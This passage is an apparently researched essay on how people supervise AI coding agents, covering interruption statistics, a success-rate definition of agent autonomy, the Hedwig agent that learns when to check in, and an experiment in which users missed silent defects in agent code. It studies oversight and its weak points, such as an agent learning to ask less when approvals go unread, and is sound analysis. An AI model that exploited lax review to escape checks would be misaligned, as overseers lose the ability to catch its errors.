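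The rise in interruptions looks more like a sign of skill, but it could result from the shift toward automatic approval. For that shift alone to explain the rise, users would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns when approving by hand and 21 percent when approving automatically, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that large is possible, because a person who approves actions in advance can refuse one instead of interrupting. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

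The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), or because they already had enough help (7 percent). The count also omits earlier supervision, which begins when developers configure agents and plan the work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The paper describes developers' oversight methods as improvised and still changing.

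The study shows that experienced users supervise the agent differently, probably in part because they trust it more, but not whether they supervise it better, because Anthropic did not measure how many errors they missed. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. That is plausible because people soon stop reading routine requests, but a regulator would still need evidence that other forms of supervision catch serious mistakes.

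A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring skill. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 percent of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

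Knowing the subject mattered more than having a programming career. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 26 percent for everyone else.

The comparison controls for the type of task, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. But the expertise ratings and the outcomes came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. Some users may therefore have been rated more expert because their sessions went well. The study also measures whether users got what they wanted, which can happen even when the work contains a hidden defect.

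### Defining an agent's autonomy

Anthropic measured how much freedom people gave an agent. A definition published in March 2026 instead concerns how much it can use reliably. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the highest task complexity at which an agent still meets a chosen success rate:

autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

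Here k is the complexity of a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and H is the required success rate. Complexity is the number of distinct steps in a task, counted after software has grouped low-level actions such as mouse clicks into meaningful units. If an agent succeeds on 95 percent of two-step tasks, 85 percent of five-step tasks and 60 percent of eight-step tasks, its autonomy is 5 when H is 80 percent and 2 when H is 90 percent.

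Users can act on the definition. In the researchers' example, an agent asked to implement a learning algorithm falls below an 80 percent target, so the user should divide the job into smaller parts. In the test records they collected, success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents have been developed the most.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps does not capture how steps depend on one another or how the surroundings change, both of which ALFUS tried to include. The count also leaves out risk. Ten steps on a test copy of a database are far safer than one irreversible step on the real one. The formula can also mislead if success does not fall steadily as steps are added. An agent that fails most four-step tasks but happens to do well on a few six-step ones would score 6. Stopping at the first level where the agent misses the target would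 be safer.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose work Anthropic cites, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role instead. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it with the agent, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver decides only on certain actions, and an observer watches. The scheme shows what a person must be able to do at each level but, like the older scales for machines, does not specify which tasks suit which role or how good the person must be.

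An agent could learn when to change roles. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that works much like a competence-aware system. It learns when to check in with a developer from their approvals, refusals and corrections, and from features such as the size of a change and its security risk. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about a more sensitive file after three refusals. Developers can also set absolute bans and withdraw permissions.

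Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes with two simulated developers. With the cautious developer, Hedwig asked for review of all four changes that another AI model judged to need it, and of two that did not. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked for review of two of the four and made no unnecessary requests. With the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test is far too small to establish which is safer. Hedwig also has the same weakness as the learning car, because it learns to ask less often when a developer approves changes without reading them.

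### Who catches the agent's errors?

In an October 2026 experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They resolved the silent defects in only 10 of 36 tasks at first and 18 of 35 later, and were often highly confident in code that was wrong. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants who rated their own Python skill higher supervised better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

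This study was small, its tasks were short, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. It is still more direct evidence about supervision than hundreds of thousands of sessions in which nobody knew what the user had missed. It suggests that time spent with an agent is a poor basis for wider permission compared with knowledge of the work.

Familiarity may even make people less careful. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they checked a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing well. Another said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything, which is the loss of skill Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

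The results also show how the required success rate could depend on the supervisor. Suppose a company will accept two uncaught failures in every 100 tasks. If its reviewers catch 28 percent of failures, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants initially caught silent defects, the agent has to succeed about 97 percent of the time. At the participants' later rate of 51 percent, the agent has to succeed about 96 percent of the time. If reviewers catch 90 percent of failures, the agent only has to succeed 80 percent of the time. By Wang's definition, the same agent could therefore take on more complex tasks under a better reviewer.

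Software companies are unusually well placed to measure that skill. They can plant known defects in an agent's work, record which ones each reviewer finds and remove the rest before release. Planting defects regularly in ordinary work would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.
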